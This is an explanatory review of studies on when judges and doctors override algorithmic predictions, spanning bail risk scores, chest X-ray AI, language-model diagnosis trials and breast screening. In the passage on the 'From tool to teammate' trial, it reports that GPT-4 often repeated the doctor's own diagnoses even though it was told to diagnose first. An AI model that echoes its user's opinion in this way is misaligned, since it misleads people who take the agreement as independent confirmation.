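Some of this increase may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so a few judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The difference across that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

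As a further check, Albright examined people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges can see that these people are low risk with little help from a score. The share of lenient decisions for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The recommendation depended on a political choice as well as on the score. About 90 percent of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been making lenient decisions in only 32 percent. To preserve that rate, the recommendation would have had to apply only to scores below 4. The legislature set the cutoff at 14, which asked judges to be much more lenient without claiming that any defendant was less dangerous than they thought.

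Albright studied bail decisions but did not estimate whether the additional lenient decisions led to more missed court dates or arrests, so the study can't show whether judges should have followed the recommendation more often.

### Blame

Albright suggests that Kentucky's law changed the consequences judges faced for a mistake. When a released defendant commits a crime, people may blame the judge, but if the law recommended release, the judge can share the blame with the legislature. Most judges already knew the risk level, so the law should have changed very little if they treated a recommendation only as information about risk.

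A judge releases a defendant when the predicted risk of misconduct is below a cutoff, which equals the benefit of release divided by the harm from misconduct. That harm may include damage to the judge's own reputation, which a recommendation to release could reduce. If the recommendation halves the total harm, the cutoff doubles, and the judge releases more people even though their predicted risks haven't changed.

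The Kentucky results fit this theory but don't prove it. They show that the recommendation affected judges beyond the information it gave them about risk. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid having to explain an override.

Some other evidence also suggests that blame plays a role. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely explained releases by saying the law forced them, and the case of a Milwaukee prosecutor whose office was criticized for requesting low bail contrary to the risk assessment. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's election study, judges followed more recommendations to detain shortly before facing voters, which is also consistent with a concern about blame.

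Virginia intended its separate risk score for sex offenders only to allow longer sentences. A high score raised the upper limit of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. But after judges began to receive the score, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score gave them a second opinion to cite in support of a lighter sentence. The score only ranks people and gives no probability of reoffending, so it probably didn't teach judges that these offenders as a group were less dangerous than they had thought.

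Fear of blame affects some officials more than others. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, even though releasing someone against a recommendation exposes a judge to the most criticism. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode recommendations to detain, according to Hausman, who thinks this may reflect their lack of independence. When the agency stopped recommending release, its release rate fell by half, though it changed the risk score at the same time.

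An override rate is a poor measure of how often people disagree with a prediction, because judges may follow a score they think is wrong to protect themselves from blame, or override one they agree with out of mercy. Either motive can also affect some groups of defendants more than others. In an earlier presentation of the Kentucky research, Albright reported that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

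### The Dane County trial

Researchers studying Virginia and Kentucky had to assume that no other change at the time affected only one group of cases. A randomized trial avoids that assumption. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court official who set bail received the PSA scores and a recommendation based on them in a random half of first hearings, and decided without them in the other half.

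The official could release people on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or require cash bail. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the recommendations shifted these decisions modestly in the expected direction. The effect is easy to see among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest:

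| Decision | With the PSA | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

But outcomes did not improve. Across all cases, 28 percent of defendants were arrested again when the official had the PSA and 27 percent when the official did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial disparities.

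Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for the risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. If a score hardly separates risky people from safe ones, following it more closely will not help much.

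Second, bail itself made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with a small cash bail, and that the other 95 percent would behave the same way in either case. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 of every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail would deter 5 percent of those 13, the change would prevent less than one arrest for every 100 people with that score.

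This second explanation limits what the trial can show about overrides. If bail hardly affects behavior, even an official with perfect foresight could not reduce arrests much by choosing who has to pay bail. The arrest rate would stay about the same regardless of whether officials were right to override the PSA.

### The judge compared with the score alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they analyzed interim data from the same trial. They counted cash bail as unnecessary if the defendant would not have been arrested again on a signature bond, and they counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant was arrested again.

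The data cover 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases, usually because the PSA was stricter. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. It did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes of either kind, so it doesn't seem to have helped the judge better choose when to override the PSA.

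The researchers also wanted to know how the PSA would have performed if it had made every decision. The trial had no group in which it did, so they calculated bounds on its performance. To see how the bounds work, suppose the judge and the PSA disagree about 30 of 100 people.

- The judge gives 20 of them a signature bond, but the PSA recommends cash bail. Their behavior is on record: six were arrested again and 14 were not. The PSA would have avoided the judge's six mistakes but imposed bail unnecessarily on 14 people.
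- The judge requires cash bail from the other ten, but the PSA recommends a signature bond. Nobody knows how many of them, x, would have been arrested on a signature bond. The PSA would have made x mistakes by releasing them, but spared the other 10 − x unnecessary bail.

The people about whom they agree don't affect the comparison. The difference between the PSA and the judge therefore depends only on x, which must be between 0 and 10:

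| x | Extra unnecessary bail under the PSA | Extra mistaken signature bonds under the PSA | Extra mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| 5 | +9 | −1 | +8 |
| 10 | +14 | +4 | +18 |

Following the PSA would lead to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions whatever x is, but it might lead to slightly fewer mistakes in total. The bounds are informative here because the PSA is usually stricter than the judge. In most disagreements, the judge released the person on a signature bond, without a deposit, so the person's behavior after release is on record. In the actual study, randomization narrows the bounds further, because researchers can combine cases where the judge saw the PSA with cases where the judge did not.

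The real results were similar. The PSA alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, but there was generally no clear difference in mistaken signature bonds. Whether the judge did better overall therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

In the example, let an unnecessary bail be r times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. The case most favorable to the PSA is x = 0, where following the PSA would lead to four more unnecessary bails and six fewer mistaken signature bonds than the judge's decisions. The judge still does better if 4r > 6, which means r > 1.5. Using the real data and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge is preferable if an unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. Below that ratio, the data don't settle the question. The researchers tried ratios from 0.01 to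 100 and never found clear evidence in favor of the PSA.

They also looked for the kinds of cases in which the judge should follow the PSA. Their method selected only people with fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests, plus a warning of violence. Following the PSA in those cases would reduce the overall rate of mistakes by at least 0.4 percentage points, a tiny guaranteed benefit. The method requires strong evidence for replacing the judge's decision with the algorithm's, so it could miss other cases where following the PSA would help.

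Finally, the researchers asked Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, to choose between cash bail and release for each person. Its choices would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's. This was a weak test of what AI can do. Llama 3 is an old model, and it received only the facts that go into the PSA, without the other information the judge had. The researchers also used a single prompt with a yes-or-no answer and did not adjust how strict the model was. The result shows that this model was stricter than the judge, but it does not show whether the model ranked defendants better or worse.

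### Why the court studies seem to disagree

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 percent of judges did worse than the score, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. Both findings can be true, mainly because the studies compare different things.

Angelova and colleagues move the algorithm's cutoff until it releases the same share of defendants as the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues keep the cutoff that Dane County chose, which was stricter than the judge. A score that ranks people better than a judge can still impose more unnecessary bail if its cutoff is strict enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested on a signature bond:

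| Who decides | People given cash bail | Unnecessary bail | Mistaken signature bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 19 |
| Score with its own cutoff | 40 | 24 | 9 |
| Score with the cutoff moved to match the judge | 20 | 10 | 15 |

With its own cutoff, the score makes as many mistakes in total as the judge, but more of its mistakes are unnecessary cash bail. Anyone who considers those mistakes worse will prefer the judge. When both give cash bail to 20 people, the score makes fewer mistakes of each kind. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not compare the PSA and the judge at equal rates of cash bail, so their study doesn't show which ranked defendants better.

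The choice of method matters less in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the algorithm would have released 84.5 percent of defendants and the judges released about 83 percent. The two release rates differed much more in Dane County. If county officials think their recommendations are too strict, they can change the cutoff without changing the score, but a new cutoff can't help judges who rank defendants badly.

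The studies also rely on different assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues allow for every possible outcome among people whose behavior on a signature bond was not observed. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from lenient judges, which gives a more definite answer but depends on the shape of the line used to extrapolate.

The tools and the judges also differ. If the PSA predicts as poorly in Dane County as Danser and colleagues suspect, it might do worse than the judge at any cutoff. And in a court with 62 judges whose skill varies widely, an average doesn't show the few who did better than the score. Dane County's decisions may have come from such a judge, or from one whose mistakes were less serious than those a strict recommendation would have caused.

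The Virginia studies and the main results of the Dane County trial compare judges who had a score with judges who didn't. A finding of no improvement could mean that the score was better than the judges but they overrode it in the cases where it would have helped, or that the score was too weak to help anyone. To tell which is true, researchers need to know how the score would have done alone, with a cutoff that made it as lenient as the judges.

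## Experiments that give clinicians an algorithm's prediction

The court studies rarely included all three kinds of decision they needed to compare: those made by people alone, by people with a score, and from the score alone. Medical researchers can often compare all three. They ask doctors to diagnose past cases again and show the algorithm's prediction to only some of them. No patient's treatment depends on the answers, so the researchers can choose at random which doctors see the prediction.

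### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a hospital group in Vietnam. Each radiologist worked under four conditions:

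| | Without AI prediction | With AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without patient history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With patient history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an image-recognition algorithm trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. CheXpert gives a probability for each of several abnormalities and uses only the image, so the history gave radiologists information the algorithm didn't have. The radiologists studied 50 examples of its output before they began.

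For each abnormality, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: an abnormality of the heart or central chest, and airspace opacity, which is a cloudy area in the lung that can come from fluid, pus or blood.

To decide who was right, the researchers had five chest specialists read every X-ray along with the patient's history. They counted an abnormality as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50 percent. This standard avoids the problem of selective labels because the specialists judged every patient, regardless of earlier decisions. But it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Many lung conditions have no definitive test. The researchers got similar results with several other standards.

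Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. The other 68 read the same X-rays both with and without the AI's prediction, 33 of them with at least two weeks between readings. Comparing their readings shows how the prediction changed each radiologist's opinion of a given patient.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality about 85 percent of the time. A statistical formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's own did so 88 percent of the time. The radiologists therefore knew something useful that the algorithm did not, like the emergency doctors in the study by Alur and colleagues.

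Seeing the AI's prediction did not make the radiologists significantly more accurate, and they took about 4 percent longer. The gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, so they did pay attention to it. The patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4 percent. Carelessness is unlikely to explain why the prediction didn't help more, because bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the scans.

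The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The prediction improved accuracy when the AI gave an abnormality a low probability, and reduced it when the AI's probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but made radiologists less accurate when they had confidently ruled out an abnormality, usually correctly. Someone who used the prediction correctly would not become less accurate in any of these groups, because they could always ignore it, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence badly.

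### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a radiologist's own reading with the AI's prediction. The radiologist starts with the odds of disease based on their own reading and multiplies them by how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Both groups should consist of patients whose X-rays look the same to the radiologist.

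Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20 percent chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a prediction that is 16 times as common among such patients with the disease as among those without it. The odds should rise to 16 to 4, a chance of 80 percent. A radiologist who gives the prediction only a quarter of its proper weight multiplies the odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and arrives at odds of 2 to 4, a chance of 33 percent.

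Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They measure it with a model in which the weights are exponents:

final odds = (odds from own reading)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

Someone who follows Bayes' rule would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's prediction (b) and their own reading (d). In the version of the model that best fits the data, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88.

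The AI sometimes did harm because radiologists made a second mistake, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen, even though both had looked at the same image and so shared much of their evidence. Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm, because if a radiologist gives their own reading full weight and moves in the right direction but not far enough, any decision that changes will improve.

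An invented group of 1,000 patients shows how this can push a radiologist the wrong way:

| Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 |
| AI gives a 25% probability | 30 | 90 |
| Radiologist sees a suspicious shadow | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 20 | 40 |

A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the risk at 50 percent. The AI then predicts 25 percent. Across all patients, that prediction is three times as common among those with the disease (30 of 100) as among those without it (90 of 900). A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will therefore triple the odds and raise the estimated risk from 50 to 75 percent.

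But among patients with a suspicious shadow, the AI gives 25 percent to 20 of the 80 who have the disease and 40 of the 80 who do not. The true risk for patients given 25 percent is therefore 20 in 60, or 33 percent. The prediction is reassuring because most patients with the disease get a higher one. The radiologist's estimate should have fallen from 50 percent to 33, but it rose to 75. Giving the AI only a quarter of its weight limits the rise to 57 percent, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

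The real radiologists behaved in much this way. When the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, they reported higher probabilities on average than they did without it, though correct use of the prediction would have lowered them. The researchers also compared the correct change in each reading with the change that someone would make by ignoring the overlap. They then checked what the AI's prediction had done to the radiologists' average error, the distance between their probability and the specialists' answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

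| Change a person would make by ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Effect of the AI's prediction on average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the readings and the smaller losses in the rest nearly cancel out. If the radiologists' only mistake had been to underweight the AI's prediction, seeing it should have reduced errors in all three rows.

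The estimates depend on how well the researchers inferred what each radiologist knew from the probabilities the radiologist reported without the AI. If a radiologist noticed something those probabilities did not reflect, the calculated overlap could be wrong. The finding that uncertain predictions did harm does not depend on this inference, because it comes directly from the random assignment.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight.

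### Which radiologists gained

About 48 percent of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used the same data but a broader set of 15 findings to look for differences between those who improved and those who did not. Average accuracy on these findings was 90.1 percent without the AI and 90.6 percent with it.

Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and so did better-calibrated ones. A well-calibrated radiologist is right about as often as they expect to be, and so has a better idea of when to accept help. Radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more than others who were equally accurate. The gain was about 0.7 points larger for those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower, at the same level of calibration. These are correlations, and the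 one for calibration disappears in some of Martin's checks. They suggest that a doctor who knows little but is aware of it may work better with an algorithm than an overconfident doctor of the same ability.

### Assigning each case to a radiologist or the AI

Since the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues considered not asking them to combine it. In their scheme, the AI reads every X-ray first. Depending on its prediction, the case then goes to one of three places: the AI alone, a radiologist who does not see the prediction, or a radiologist who does. The rule picks whichever has the lowest expected cost:

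cost = m × V + C

Here V is the expected harm from errors, counted in missed diagnoses, and m is the dollar cost of one missed diagnosis. A false alarm counts as about half a missed diagnosis, a ratio the researchers estimated from the radiologists' recommendations. C is the cost of the radiologist's time, about $10 a case, or zero if the AI decides alone.

For airspace opacity, the AI would decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, up to about half. The AI still decides the cases where it predicts with high confidence that nothing is wrong. Seeing its prediction helped radiologists on those cases, but the AI alone did even better. Radiologists decide many of the cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain, mostly without seeing it, because uncertain predictions make their decisions worse. Few cases go to radiologists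 who see the prediction, though many more would if radiologists used Bayes' rule.

This rule almost eliminates overrides, because either the AI or a radiologist usually decides each case alone. Based on calculations from the experiment, it would reduce both errors and reading time compared with sending every X-ray to a radiologist, but the study did not test the rule in a hospital. Radiologists who receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may guess that this is why they received them, and read them differently. The calculations were also done for one abnormality at a time, whereas a real patient may need a radiologist to look for several.

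The results may not apply to radiologists who have used the same algorithm for years, since feedback could teach them when to trust it. Radiologists also don't always give an algorithm's predictions too little weight. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A hospital therefore cannot fix the problem just by telling its radiologists to trust the AI more, because they need to trust it more in some cases and less in others.

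### Language models and diagnosis

Whereas CheXpert gives a doctor a few numbers, a large language model can read a description of a patient, list possible diagnoses and explain its reasons, which might help the doctor decide whether to accept its answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the first widely discussed trial of this. They gave 50 doctors written descriptions of difficult cases and let a randomly chosen half use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, along with the usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the doctors' reasoning and final diagnoses.

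The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 percent on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. If poor prompts were the cause, the result would be weak evidence about overrides, because many of the doctors would never have seen the model's best answer.

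A second trial with GPT-4 was more encouraging. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such trials.

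### When every doctor sees the model's answer

Later trials have largely removed the problem of prompting. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but set up GPT-4 in advance to diagnose each case, compare its answer with the doctor's, and comment on the differences. Some of the seventy doctors saw the AI's answer before giving their own, and the others answered first and could then revise their answer.

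| Who answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

This time the AI clearly helped. Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's answer, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But doctors who started from the AI's answer scored two points below it, a gap that could be due to chance, so there is no sign that their changes improved it on average. An earlier version of the study, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), reports that the AI's score comes from only 30 responses, too few to detect a small difference in either direction.

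The trial also found that the doctor's opinion could influence the AI's diagnoses, even though the researchers had told the AI to diagnose each case before considering that opinion. In a sample of cases where the doctor had answered first, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. Where the AI had answered first, it listed all three of another doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3 percent of the time. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is making the radiologists' second mistake, because the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it.

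*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Ninety-seven doctors, most of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. They included the correct diagnosis in 37.2 percent of cases without the AI and 57.5 percent after seeing its suggestions. GPT-5 alone included it in 77.1 percent.

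This trial recorded what doctors did with each suggestion, so it comes close to a direct test of overrides. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctor corrected the mistake in 85 of these and kept a wrong answer in the other 93, or about half. Of 69 responses that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion.

Those counts probably overstate the AI's contribution, because doctors in the AI group were right only 25.4 percent of the time before they saw any suggestions, compared with 37.2 percent in the group that never had AI. They may have made less effort because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups' final answers avoids this problem. The doctors were also unpaid volunteers. Those without AI had no other reference sources, so a doctor with a search engine might have gained less from the AI.

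### A gain over unaided doctors

To find out whether doctors' judgment adds anything to an AI's, researchers have to compare doctors who used the AI with the AI alone, on the same cases. In the kidney trial, doctors' accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points when they used GPT-5, but they were still about 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 alone. The improvement in the doctors' accuracy therefore doesn't show that doctors and AI work best together.

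Many trials report only a gain over unaided doctors. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly gave some doctors a model designed for rare diseases. Doctors with the model diagnosed 49.4 percent of cases correctly, compared with 28.0 percent for doctors who had only the internet. But when doctors with the model were wrong, they were highly confident 66 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for doctors without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors who had AI help during simulated appointments included the right diagnosis in 75 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent without it. Neither comparison shows whether the doctors improved on the AI's answer.

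In at least one exception, medical students using GPT-4o made more accurate diagnoses than GPT-4o did alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed three cases. Those with GPT-4o were right 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. The result could depend heavily on which three cases the researchers chose, but it shows that people can sometimes improve on a model even when they know much less than a specialist.

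Human and AI diagnoses can also complement each other when no one has to decide how much weight to give each. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining the answers of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. People and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. Similarly, Kuncel and colleagues found that in hiring, formulas made better use of people's impressions than people did.

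Written cases may make the models look better than they are, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. But models have also done well on real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study of emergency patients in Boston. Using only the records available at the time, an OpenAI reasoning model made more accurate diagnoses overall than two experienced doctors. Doctors and nurses had written those records, so the study does not show that the model could have collected the facts without them.

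### Breast screening and other routine care

Researchers need to introduce AI into real care to learn whether patients end up healthier, because experiments with past cases cannot show this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial covered here, which compared two ways of screening about 106,000 women in Sweden for breast cancer between 2021 and 2022. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, the AI sorted mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, as The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains, and also helped radiologists detect cancers.

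The main results appear in summaries by the medical reference service epocrates and in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026):

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

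AI support found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because screening either missed them or came too early to find them. The AI group had slightly fewer of these cancers, roughly 82 against 93, but the difference could be due to chance. Fewer of the AI group's cases had dangerous features.

The first and third rows imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The share of cancers detected therefore rose mostly because screening found more of them, and only slightly because fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced after the study's follow-up ended, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these possibilities.

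The trial is good evidence for this way of using AI, but a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so AI never decided alone. The results cannot show whether radiologists improved on the AI by dismissing some of what it flagged, or whether they dismissed cancers it had correctly found. To learn that, researchers would have to follow the women whose flagged mammograms were dismissed and count how many turned out to have cancer.

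*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studies such disagreements for another condition, pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. It covers more than 100,000 scans that nearly 400 radiologists read while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some still rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all. Patients' death rates did not change.

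A falling override rate may mean that the radiologists learned the tool was reliable, or that they stopped checking it carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham reports some evidence on the opposite kind of override, in which a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 percent of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot. Many of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but treatment could have dissolved some clots by then, and patients who had another scan may have differed from those who did not.

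Language models have been studied less in routine care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where researchers randomly gave some clinicians help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0 percent of the others, with no significant difference after statistical adjustment. Failures were so rare in both groups that there was little room for improvement. Better scores on difficult written cases may not carry over to ordinary cases.

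### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) brings together 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and many other fields. It compares how well people working with AI performed against people alone, and against whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats both comparisons with experiments on generative AI, such as language models. Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier study. AI agents now find and read the papers, and add new ones as they appear.

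| People with AI, compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In a typical experiment, people performed considerably better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This pattern has held with generative AI.

How well people and AI perform together depends on which is more capable alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 study, when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, so people's departures from its answers did more harm than good on average. As AI improves, more tasks will fall into this second group unless people also get better at choosing when to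 depart from its answers.

The second row of the table somewhat understates how well people and AI perform together. Researchers pick the better of the two after seeing the results, and the one that had good luck in the experiment is more likely to be picked. Even if people, AI and the combination were all equally good, the combination would seem slightly worse than the winner. An organization that has to choose in advance may not know whether people or AI will do better. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap when the AI is far ahead, as GPT-5 was in the kidney trial.

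There is also much less evidence for the second comparison. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis come with a measurement of how the AI did alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. Results vary widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the AI agents' work, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or task.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the same part. This fits the rule that Agarwal and colleagues propose for X-rays, under which most cases go to either the radiologist or the AI. But the finding is a correlation across experiments, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in their tasks, people or models.

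## What the evidence implies for the economic value of judgment

An organization that lets people override an algorithm pays for their time and gets better or worse decisions in return. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often they override, how much a typical override gains or loses, and what their time costs:

value of discretion per case = q × g − c

q is the share of cases in which the person overrides the algorithm, g is the average net gain per override, and c is the cost of the person's time per case. Harmful overrides count as losses in g. The cost applies to every case because someone has to review them all to find the few that need a different decision.

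Suppose a radiologist's time costs $10 a scan and the radiologist overrides the AI on 5 percent of scans. Discretion pays for itself only if the average override is worth more than $200. If half the overrides do $500 of good and the other half do $300 of harm, the average is $100, and the hospital loses $5 a scan.

### The cost of overrides in the bail court

The judges Angelova and colleagues studied released 83 percent of 37,855 defendants, or about 31,400 people. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher among these people than among those the algorithm would have released at the same release rates. Applied to 31,400 people, that difference is roughly 750 more released defendants with misconduct over nearly three and a half years.

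The judges overrode 6,926 recommendations, so the gain per override (g) was about −0.11, or one more defendant with misconduct for every nine overrides. They overrode 18% of recommendations (q = 0.18), so q × g is about −0.02, or two more such defendants per 100 cases. These figures are approximate because the 2.4 points come from comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, not at the city's cutoff.

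The calculation assumes that the estimate of 2.4 points is right. Allowing for chance, the total could be from about 440 to 1,070. If the low scorers whom judges jailed would have behaved like those they released, the gap would be 1.5 points and the total about 470. The calculation also treats all misconduct as equally serious, leaves out judges' other aims, and assumes that defendants would have behaved the same way if a formula had released them.

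Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 offenses a year, which they value at $2.8 million, or roughly $9,000 each. (Their count may be higher than 750 defendants would imply because some people commit more than one offense.) The dollar figure is deliberately low because they used the least costly crime in each category, counting every violent offense as an assault. The judges' time hardly affects the result because hearings last less than five minutes.

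The researchers also estimated the costs and benefits of releasing everyone. About 1,950 more people would go free each year, gaining an estimated $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits, or nearly $30,000 per person. They estimated that about 170 more defendants a year would engage in misconduct, at a cost of $9,000 each, or $1.6 million in total.

At these prices, deciding how many people to jail matters about 20 times as much as deciding which ones. The price of detention is uncertain because it comes from research on defendants whose release depended on which judge they happened to get, and it may not apply to people whom every judge would jail. But even at a much lower price, the number of people detained would still matter more than which people are detained, and the comparison between judges and the algorithm deliberately holds that number fixed.

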